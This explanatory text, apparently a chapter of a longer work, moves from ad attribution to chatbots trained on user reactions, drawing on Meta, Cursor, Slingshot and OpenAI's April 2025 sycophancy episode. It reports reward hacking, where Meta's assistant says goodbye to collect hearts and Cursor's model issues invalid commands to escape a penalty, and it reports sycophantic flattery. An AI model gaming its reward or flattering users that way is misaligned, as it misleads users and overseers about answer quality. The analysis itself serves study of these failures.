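Since most campaigns have no control group, platforms use an attribution rule to decide which ad gets credit for a sale. Under last-click attribution, the last ad the buyer clicked gets the credit if the click came within a set period before the sale, often seven days. Meta's default rule is broader. According to Logical Position's *Beyond Last Click*, it credits the last Meta ad the buyer clicked in the previous seven days or, if there was no click, the last one the buyer saw in the previous day. Credit without a click is called view-through credit.

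The rule affects who sees an ad as well as the advertiser's reports, because Meta's system learns from credited conversions whom to show an ad to, as Haus' *Meta is changing its attribution settings* points out. Haus sells ad measurement, but the point follows from how conversion bidding works. Meta also changed its definitions in early 2026. According to Berberi's *How Meta Ads Attribution Actually Works in 2026*, it redefined a click, added a category for people who engage with an ad, and cut the viewing time that counts as engagement with a video from ten seconds to five. A campaign's reported conversions could therefore change even if its sales did not.

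Last-click credit favours ads that appear just before a purchase. Suppose a woman reads an article about walking boots, decides on a pair, searches for the shop by name and clicks on its ad. The search ad gets all the credit, even though she had already chosen the boots. An agency that wants to report a low cost per sale can buy more ads on searches for the shop's name, as eBay did with its own name.

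Retargeting means showing ads to people who have visited the shop's website or left something in their basket. These people buy at a high rate, so retargeting produces cheap recorded conversions even when the ads don't change anyone's decision to buy. A system that maximises sales credited to its ads will find these shoppers even if no one intends it to. Some people do come back because of a reminder, but only a comparison with a holdout group that isn't shown the ads can measure how many.

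View-through credit exists because click counts miss sales that an ad causes without a click, a problem Lewis, Rao and Reiley discuss in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*. But it also rewards ads that nobody notices. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the boot shop's past customers buys something on any given day. An ad network shows 500,000 of them a tiny banner at the bottom of a page, at $1 per thousand impressions. Under a one-day view rule, the network can claim 500 sales for $500, even if all 500 buyers would have bought anyway. The network earns most by buying the cheapest ad space that reaches the people most likely to buy.

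Leads, such as requests for a quote, can be worthless even when they are incremental, meaning they would not have happened without the ad. A company that installs solar panels might optimise for completed enquiry forms because contracts are too rare. The system then shows the ad to people likely to fill in forms, including many who rent their homes or are only curious. A website that earns a fee for each lead might also submit invented names. The installer can reduce the problem by reporting which enquiries became contracts. Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* describes such tools, including a link to the advertiser's customer records and options to optimise for profit or for a customer's predicted lifetime value. However, the installer then has few conversions again and must wait longer for them.

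### Bidding on incremental conversions

In principle a system could bid $V\,\Delta(x)$ for each impression, where $V$ is the value of a sale and $\Delta(x)$ is how much the ad raises the probability of one, but $\Delta(x)$ is hard to estimate. Advertisers can check a conversion model's prediction against what a person did, but they can't observe what the same person would have done both with and without the ad. They can only compare a group that saw the ad with a group that didn't, and for most ads the difference is small and noisy.

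One way around this is to pool many trials. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, trained a model on 2,226 Meta trials, with each campaign as one example. The model's inputs were the campaign's settings, the share of the audience that saw the ad, the test group's purchase rate and the number of last-click conversions. Its output was the number of incremental conversions per dollar, which the trial had measured. Once trained, the model can estimate this number for campaigns with no control group.

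Last-click conversions were a very useful input to the model, despite being biased. Taken at face value, they overstated incremental conversions by a factor of 1.33 on average (1.2 for e-commerce firms, 1.5 for retailers and 2.0 for travel companies) and explained only 19% of the variation between campaigns in incremental conversions per dollar. The trained model, which could learn how far to discount them for each kind of campaign, explained 88%. If an advertiser continues only campaigns that clear some threshold, decisions based on the model would differ from those based on a trial in 8–12% of cases, compared with 12–20% for raw last-click counts.

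The model was less accurate for advertisers and years missing from its training data. It explained 72% of the variation for new advertisers, and its accuracy dropped by about 21 percentage points when predicting a missing year. With only 50 training trials, it explained 37%, so the method suits a large platform better than a single advertiser. The method also depends on a stable relationship between last-click conversions and incremental ones. That relationship may change if a platform starts to optimise for the model's predictions, and the platform will need new trials to check whether it has.

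Platforms have begun to sell products based on these ideas. Amazon uses a version of the method to divide credit among ads, and Gordon and colleagues say that Meta independently developed a similar approach for its Incremental Attribution. (Moakler works for Meta, and the other two also hold positions at Amazon.) WorkMagic's *Incremental Attribution on Meta* dates the product's launch to April 2025. When an advertiser chooses the setting, the system changes its report and also looks for people whose purchases it expects the ad to cause. For the boot shop, that should mean fewer ads for returning shoppers and more for new ones.

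Advertisers who tested Meta's incremental option saw an average improvement of 20%, according to Search Engine Land. If that was measured by Meta's own estimate of incremental conversions, it would be weak evidence, because the system optimises for that estimate and Meta also sells the ads. A separate holdout would be a much better check. Advertisers can also run their own geographic tests, as eBay did. In 2026 Google made its tool for this, GeoX, available worldwide as part of Meridian, its software for estimating how much each kind of marketing adds to sales.

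### Why conversions can still beat clicks

An advertiser choosing between clicks and conversions only needs to know which one brings in more incremental customers for the same money, even if neither measures causation. Aiming ads at likely buyers did this better than aiming them at likely clickers in most of the Meta campaigns that Wernerfelt and colleagues studied, although the system didn't try to work out who would have bought anyway.

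The 2,226 trials suggest why. Across campaigns, the rank correlation between last-click conversions per dollar and incremental conversions per dollar was 0.89. A campaign with more recorded sales per dollar usually caused more sales per dollar too, even though the recorded totals were too high. An overstatement that was the same everywhere would do little harm. If the boot shop knew its records always overstated the ad's effect by a third, it could set a target of $7.50 per recorded sale in order to pay $10 per incremental one. Advertisers put money in the wrong place when the overstatement varies, as it does between returning and new shoppers.

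All of this evidence comes from Facebook and Instagram, where people are mostly looking at posts when an ad interrupts them. If someone stops scrolling, clicks and buys, there is a fair chance the ad made a difference. Gordon and colleagues warn against assuming the same of search ads, which people often see after they have decided to buy. Optimising for conversions wouldn't have helped eBay with the ads it ran on searches for its own name, because nearly everyone who clicked on them and bought something would have come to the site anyway.

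## Training chatbots on user reactions

A shop can report its sales to the search engine that ran its ad, but chatbot users rarely report whether an answer helped. Someone asks how to word a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, reads the answer and closes the app, and the developer never finds out whether the landlord fixed it. The developer does have a record of how people behaved in the app. Some tap a thumbs-up or a heart, some ask for a different answer, and some send another message. Developers can train a chatbot on any of these reactions, and two studies from Meta describe in detail what happened when the company tried.

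### From a reaction to a reward

The developer starts by logging each answer, the conversation that led up to it and whether the user reacted. It then trains a reward model on the log, in this case a classifier that predicts the probability of a reaction. Since reactions aren't all that matters, the developer combines its score with others, in the simplest case by adding them up:

$$R = w_h r_h + w_s r_s + w_u r_u$$

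Here $r_h$ is a score for helpfulness and $r_s$ is a score for safety, both usually learned from paid raters, and $r_u$ is the predicted user reaction. The developer chooses the weights and then trains the language model to write answers with a high $R$. Finally, the developer runs an A/B test of the new model against the old one, and the reactions of both groups of users go into the next log.

On Facebook and YouTube, publishers needed weeks or months to adapt to a new ranking. Training a chatbot combines the ranking and the writing in one process. The chatbot writes, say, four answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developer adjusts the language model to write more like that one. The adjusted model then writes the next four answers. One of Meta's studies ran on the order of 10,000 such steps in a day or two, or about one every ten seconds. If the reward model has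 a weakness, training can exploit it long before anyone reads the results.

In one respect this makes the harm easier to measure. Facebook's experiments missed most of the change in what publishers wrote, but in an A/B test of a chatbot each group gets replies from a different version of the model, so the comparison includes changes in the writing.

### Hearts on Meta AI

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can press and hold on an answer to attach an emoji. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the assistant on one of these emojis, a heart that Meta calls a Love reaction. Users give one to about 0.1% of the assistant's messages.

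The researchers chose hearts by checking which reaction was associated with users coming back. They counted new users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day, and controlled for how much each person used the assistant that first day. When the share of answers a user hearted was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same difference in the share of thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

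These links are weak. If 30% of new users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to 31.6%, and 10 points is a very large difference for a reaction that people give to one message in a thousand. The correlation may also come from the users rather than the answers, since someone who enjoys chatting to a machine is likely both to send hearts and to return.

The classifier, P[Love], learned from a million examples, of which 100,000 had hearts. At the rate users normally give hearts, it takes about 100 million messages to collect that many. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, including good answers that people read without reacting. P[Love] still did well on new data, with an AUC of 0.85. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the average P[Love] score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

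But Meta hadn't trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. The correlation shows that P[Love] could predict hearts under ordinary changes to the model, but reward hacking can start from such a correlation. To see how training for hearts would affect the model, Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and each of the three rewards had its own set of prompts.

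| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts per message, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. A 28% increase means that about 1,280 answers per million got a heart, up from 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for that increase is 19% to 37%, and the interval for the moderate version is 1% to 19%. The real uncertainty is greater because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent dozens.

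The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, but percentages mean little for a reward score, which has no natural zero. The gap between two scores is easier to interpret. By the usual formula for turning scores into preferences, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that a rater would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the moderate version. Meta could therefore get 280 more hearts per million answers by making its answers slightly worse overall in the judgment of paid raters.

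Han and colleagues thought the moderate version struck a healthy balance. They had picked hearts because hearts were linked with retention, but they report live results only for hearts, so the study doesn't show that either version kept more users.

### Why the model said goodbye

Most visibly, answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they didn't get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

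The aggressive version also began saying goodbye. When one user typed gibberish several times, the assistant answered each time with a farewell and good wishes. In another example, the answer with the higher P[Love] score replied to a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation to say thanks. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The hearts were for the earlier answers and only coincided with the goodbye, but the log doesn't record this. The overlap did no harm in the old logs, because a goodbye usually meant that the conversation was over. Once training rewarded the goodbye itself, the model could produce one at any point. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is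 a causal failure, like moving an ad to where a reader's thumb rests.

The goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase in hearts, though. Their share of answers rose by 2.1 percentage points. If each goodbye was still twice as likely as other messages to get a heart, the extra ones would have added about 2% to the total, and the pointless ones probably got hearts less often than that. Most of the increase must have come from something else, presumably the warmer tone.

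The warmer tone is less clearly a case of reward hacking. Some users evidently liked it, and for someone who wants company it may be part of a good answer. But P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it gave lower scores to justified refusals because people seldom send a heart when the assistant refuses a request. The researchers relied on the other two reward models to compensate. They suggest that a future version could reward hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness, so that a goodbye could be rewarded when the user is leaving but not when the user has just said hello.

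### Characters trained on raters' choices

Another team at Meta relied less on user reactions, although it had more reason to train on them. It built the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These chats are mostly for entertainment, and there is seldom a correct answer to check the model's replies against. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model, eight of which came out after the public launch in July 2024.

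The team's stated goal throughout was engagement. They measured its breadth, the average share of days in a test week on which a user engaged with the characters, and its depth, the amount of engagement among people who engaged at all. Neither measure applies to a single reply, so the team used human judgments instead. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and a preference model trained on their choices supplied the main reward.

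The table shows how each release changed engagement. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the preference model scored the new version's reply above the old version's, so 50% means no difference.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' chats | Win rate, internal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
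| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight releases raised both breadth and depth, although some of the changes were small enough to be chance. Five releases had a statistically significant gain in breadth, and five had one in depth. So training on raters' opinions of what is engaging usually got people to chat more.

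Picture generation contributed to the gains along with better replies. Version 9 let characters make pictures on request, and a separate comparison estimated that this feature increased breadth by 1.7%, the same as the version's whole gain. General ability also declined. Version 7, the last before the launch, scored 50.5% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for Llama 3.1, the model it was built from.

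Version 12, the exception, had the highest win rate of any release on users' conversations, yet people who used it engaged less. On internal conversations, from Meta's testers and contractors, the preference model scored it below its predecessor. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. Because the reward was based mainly on annotators' choices, the episode also shows that developers who use paid raters can still optimise a proxy too hard.

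The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and reports that versions 13 to 15 stayed below that level, but in its own figures version 14 reached 68.1%. Version 14 also had the largest gain in breadth of any release, and version 11 had been above 65% too. One failure in eight releases is too little evidence to show what win rate is risky. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other release.

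### Why Meta kept reactions at arm's length

The characters team also trained models to predict whether users would give a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, write a comment, or continue, meaning send another message within ten minutes. The predictions of thumbs-up and continuation largely ranked versions the same way as the preference model. But Nie and colleagues decided against using these predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, because they had found several biases.

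One problem is the timing of thumbs-up ratings. If a user asks for a birthday poem and the character asks whose birthday it is, the user answers the question and gives a thumbs-up only after getting the poem. Training on thumbs-up ratings therefore favours long answers over useful questions. People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. The team compared this with the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

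The other biases come from the context of the reply. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A reward model can therefore predict reactions fairly well from the kind of conversation alone. It can also infer the user's mood from earlier messages and give little weight to the latest reply.

Information about the conversation as a whole makes a reward model look more accurate than it is. The fact that a conversation is a romance helps predict whether the user will react with a heart, but it doesn't help choose between two replies to the same message, because both belong to the same romance. The AUC of 0.85 for P[Love] comes from comparing answers in different conversations, so it may partly reflect this kind of information.

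Han and colleagues had studied part of this problem. Reaction data contain only one answer per prompt, so there are no pairs to compare. The researchers took a public set of paired comparisons, randomly discarded one answer from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest. It was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs, which shows that a reward model can work without them. But a rater had judged every answer in that dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how well a reward model works when people choose for themselves whether and when to react.

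The characters team limited the predicted thumbs-up and continuation to a milder use, helping to choose replies for the next version's training examples. The team cited the failure of version 12 as a further reason for caution. The decision concerned only the method, since engagement remained the goal and live tests of engagement still determined whether a release had succeeded.

Biases can also return through the logged conversations. In one experiment, the team removed every emoji from the reward model's input so that emojis couldn't be rewarded, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Language models imitate the style of earlier text, and the logged conversations contained emojis from the characters' earlier replies. The team has since cleaned up the prompts as well as the rewards.

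### When users adapt to the chatbot

Each test of the characters lasted seven days, but people's behaviour can change over a longer period, as Google found with its search ads. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that chatbot users also change their prompts in response to the model's previous answers, so after a while the two groups in an A/B test are asking different things.

Suppose that people give hearts to 0.05% of answers about homework and 0.25% of answers in small talk, and that a quarter of messages are small talk. The overall rate is 0.1%. If a friendlier model raises the share of small talk to 40% of messages, the rate rises to 0.13%, an increase of 30%, even if no answer is better than before. Such a shift can't fully explain Meta's 28% increase, because hearts also became more common within particular kinds of conversation, but it could have contributed.

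Adaptation can also hide improvements. If a new model is better only at tasks that people have given up asking for, a short test won't show the benefit unless they try those tasks again. MiniMax, which runs the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, says its long-term users had grown so used to their characters that even a better model could feel like a violation of a character's voice. A week-long test could therefore overrate a new model because it is novel or underrate it because it is unfamiliar.

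### Who reacts, and when

Users of the coding assistant Cider Chat also rarely react. They used the thumbs buttons on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations (around 120), according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). The paper proposes judging satisfaction from the tone of the user's next message instead, which is possible for about 83% of turns.

Hearted messages aren't a random sample of the ones people liked. They cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and at the end of conversations. If the sample were random, 100,000 hearted messages would be plenty, so rarity alone isn't a serious problem for a company as large as Meta. The display-ad industry had a similar sampling problem with its heavy clickers.

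Users' typed comments give a different impression from the reactions they tap, such as hearts. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two public collections of chatbot conversations and found that users' later messages often contained negative feedback, while positive feedback was rare. A developer who trained a chatbot on hearts would be using feedback mainly from satisfied users saying goodbye, whereas typed comments would come mainly from dissatisfied users still trying to get an answer.

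Statistical correction can help with some of this. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) groups conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of the feedback. If topic $c$ has $n_c$ of the $N$ conversations, and $y_c$ of its $m_c$ pieces of feedback are positive, the estimated quality is

$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{y_c}{m_c}$$

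Suppose 10% of conversations are role-play and 90% are homework, but each type supplies half the feedback. If 90% of the role-play feedback and 60% of the homework feedback is positive, the raw average is 75% positive. Weighting each type by its share of conversations lowers the average to 63%.

The method assumes that, within a topic, people are equally likely to leave feedback on good and bad answers. This is doubtful if annoyed users are more likely to respond, as the same paper suggests they are overall. Reweighting by topic also cannot correct for hearts that people give at the end of a conversation, since conversations on every topic end.

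Continuation, meaning whether the user sends another message, avoids the problem of rarity because it can be recorded for every reply. But its meaning is much less clear, since a user may write again because the answer was interesting or because it was wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied a group of chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots in a few months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also went on longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations in an unusual group of users, but a model trained to predict continuation could still learn them.

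### Users or paid raters

Han and colleagues defend training on reactions by arguing that real users are more representative than paid raters. Raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so a model trained on their choices learns the researchers' idea of a good answer. Users know why they asked a question, while raters are reading somebody else's conversation. There are also far more users than raters, and their aims are more varied.

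Raters' judgements are also less reliable than the word "expert" suggests. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many of their answers don't express real preferences. In its experiments, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The characters team at Meta had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies. When the team tested reward models against a single annotator's choices, trained models were hardly more accurate than an untrained one, at about 59–60%. Training made a clear difference only on pairs where all three annotators agreed, raising accuracy from 67% to 71%.

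Data on annotators' choices also goes out of date. A reward model the team trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats from that December only 51% of the time.

The objection to Meta's argument is that its "users" are only the people who happened to react. A model trained on heart reactions learns nothing directly from a student who got a correct answer about photosynthesis and left. Users also have no obligation to be careful, and they can't always tell whether an answer is true. *Users as Annotators* (2025) supports learning from users but calls the lack of quality control a critical limitation. In its method, the chatbot shows two answers and asks the user to click the better one, so that, unlike with heart reactions, the user at least compares answers to the same prompt. The method then estimates how attentive each user is and filters out careless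 choices.

There is some disagreement about whether developers could replace users' feedback with another language model's judgments of the answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that they could not. In its experiments, a model revised answers once with the user's comment and once with only the conversation.

Much depends on what a developer asks raters to do. Meta's annotators didn't use the characters they judged, but when the team asked them which reply was more engaging, training on their choices produced models that real users engaged with more. This is fairly good evidence that paid raters can stand in for users when asked the right question. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a study that went further by paying 3,603 people in five countries to rank answers by their own opinions and values, with no outside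 rubric. The researchers decide who takes part and which answers each person sees, so the choices don't come only from people who felt like sending a heart reaction. But the participants are still paid, and most of the questions don't affect their lives.

### Coding, shopping and therapy

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model on users' behaviour much faster than Meta did. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours from collecting users' responses to releasing an updated model. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

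The model exploited two gaps in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by issuing one on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor then started counting invalid commands as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward for edits after its monitoring showed the model editing less and less.

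Meta's assistant learned to ask too few questions, while Cursor's model learned to ask too many. In both cases, the reward for asking a question depended little on whether the question was useful.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. This is plausible for code, which a programmer soon has to run, but less so for a friendly conversation, where people may enjoy what is wrong with the answer. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which it didn't in either of Cursor's examples.

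In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) addressed which follow-up queries a shopping assistant at Alibaba should suggest. They considered clicks too scarce at launch to train a reliable model, and pointed out that a suggestion can attract a click even if the assistant cannot answer it. Their reward multiplied three scores from another language model, for whether the assistant could answer the query, whether the query was factually sound and whether it added anything new, so a suggestion that failed on any of the three scored badly overall.

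The final model raised the number of chats by 6.8% and the number of orders by 8.5%. The experiment didn't compare training for quality with training for clicks, because the comparison model had apparently trained on the same quality reward and no group got a model trained to maximise clicks. Although Sun and colleagues didn't trust clicks as a goal, they found them useful as examples. They began training with suggestions that people had clicked, which raised the share of prompts with entirely acceptable suggestions from 52% to 77% in offline tests.

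MiniMax trains its role-play model on how often users regenerate a reply and on how long they stay. It filters these signals for bias and for a minimum level of quality, and stops training early when the replies become less varied. Overfitting often begins by the second pass through the data.

The mental-health chatbot Ash, made by Slingshot AI, uses the largest collection of signals. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make 39 predictions about what a user will do next, such as agreeing, complaining, reporting an insight or returning within a week. The version they released gave positive or negative weight to 26 of these predictions. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, users of the new version expressed more positive emotion and reported more insights,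 and more of them came back.

Before that release, the researchers compared two ways of using the same reward on simulated conversations. In one, the chatbot was left unchanged; it wrote several replies and the reward model picked the best. In the other, they trained the chatbot itself with reinforcement learning. Picking the best of eight replies had mild effects. Training more than doubled the length of replies, from 116 words to 253, without adding much content. The simulated users also agreed less and reported fewer insights, although the reward favoured both.

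Another training method produced a chatbot that wrote "later" for 70% of its words. A separate model that predicted whether users would return still rated this chatbot well above the one that picked the best of eight replies. Zhu and colleagues found the problem by reading the conversations, and they didn't release the chatbot.

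## Flattery, manipulation and deception under audience rewards

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem when they talked to a new version of ChatGPT. But the measurements looked good, and OpenAI, unlike Slingshot, released it anyway. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

The update changed GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used by default. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

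A new reward can weaken an old one just by taking up part of the total. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has weight $w$ and the primary reward has the rest, the honest answer leads by

$$(1-w)(1.0-0.4) - w(0.9-0.2) = 0.6 - 1.3w$$

Above a weight of about 0.46, training favours flattery, even though the primary reward still prefers honesty as strongly as before. (These scores are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.)

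Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the company tested a handful of candidate versions of the update on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off, because it kept prolonging conversations and validated users in over-the-top language.

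Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, the hands-on tests didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's published model guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release checks measured it. The company chose to rely on good test results over a few people's impressions.

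The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see the update had gone wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

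OpenAI thought that each change in the update might have contributed to the problem once they were combined, though people often blame the thumbs reward. The update had also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. A week after the release, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account mentions a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed.

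There seem to have been other causes too. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, before the new reward, yet Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. However, OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, so the March version may have learned from them in some other way.

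Daily return visits had also favoured HH. A return visit comes later than a thumbs-up and takes more effort, so it looks more like a conversion, but this measure didn't reveal the problem. Most users may have liked HH, since the complaints came from the most vocal ones, who aren't a random sample either. But their liking it wouldn't mean that its advice on cereal cafes was good.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In May 2025 it said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It also promised to block releases over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. In August OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, which leaves open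 whether a thumbs-up still counts as a reward.

The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo listed a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Flattery and paid raters

Paid raters can reward flattery too. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

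To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of paid raters' choices. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used these comparisons to predict which answer the rater had picked. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors. But truthfulness also improved an answer's chance of winning, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

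They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on raters' choices, on 266 misconceptions. It scored a convincing answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. The missing explanation made this comparison uneven, as did using the best of 4,096 attempts for the sycophantic answer. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

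Optimising for this reward model had mixed effects. Repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong author of a poem, became less common when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, but more common during reinforcement learning.

Agreeing with the user isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied this to three sets of human choices: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, which contains the public's votes between two chatbots' answers; and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries.

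The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

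Overall, people preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, while the other two groups showed little preference. This fits a suggestion in the newsletter Interconnects that sycophancy is more likely when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

The three datasets also differ in their questions and in the chatbots that answered them, so the gap may not come only from who did the rating. Some cells may also be small, since the researchers included any with more than 100 comparisons. In a cell close to that size, chance alone would typically move the figure by 6 or 7 points.

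An AI judge can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking criteria for 20 desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model using each set of criteria and counted how often it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. On average it failed on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite quality. But they had picked these qualities because they expected them to cause problems. When they tested 20 random qualities, the failure rate was higher for some and lower for others than for their opposites.

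Another of their experiments tested memory, one of the causes OpenAI suspected. They gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's question. The rate of inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the question.

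Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and only then on people's preferences. To see how much sycophancy comes from the preference data, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three open model families after each stage, using three tests of sycophancy. By the end of the imitation stage, every score was at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase came in a stage that rewarded one model, OLMo 3, for answers a program can check. Its score for echoing users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, although the reward did not depend on anyone's approval.

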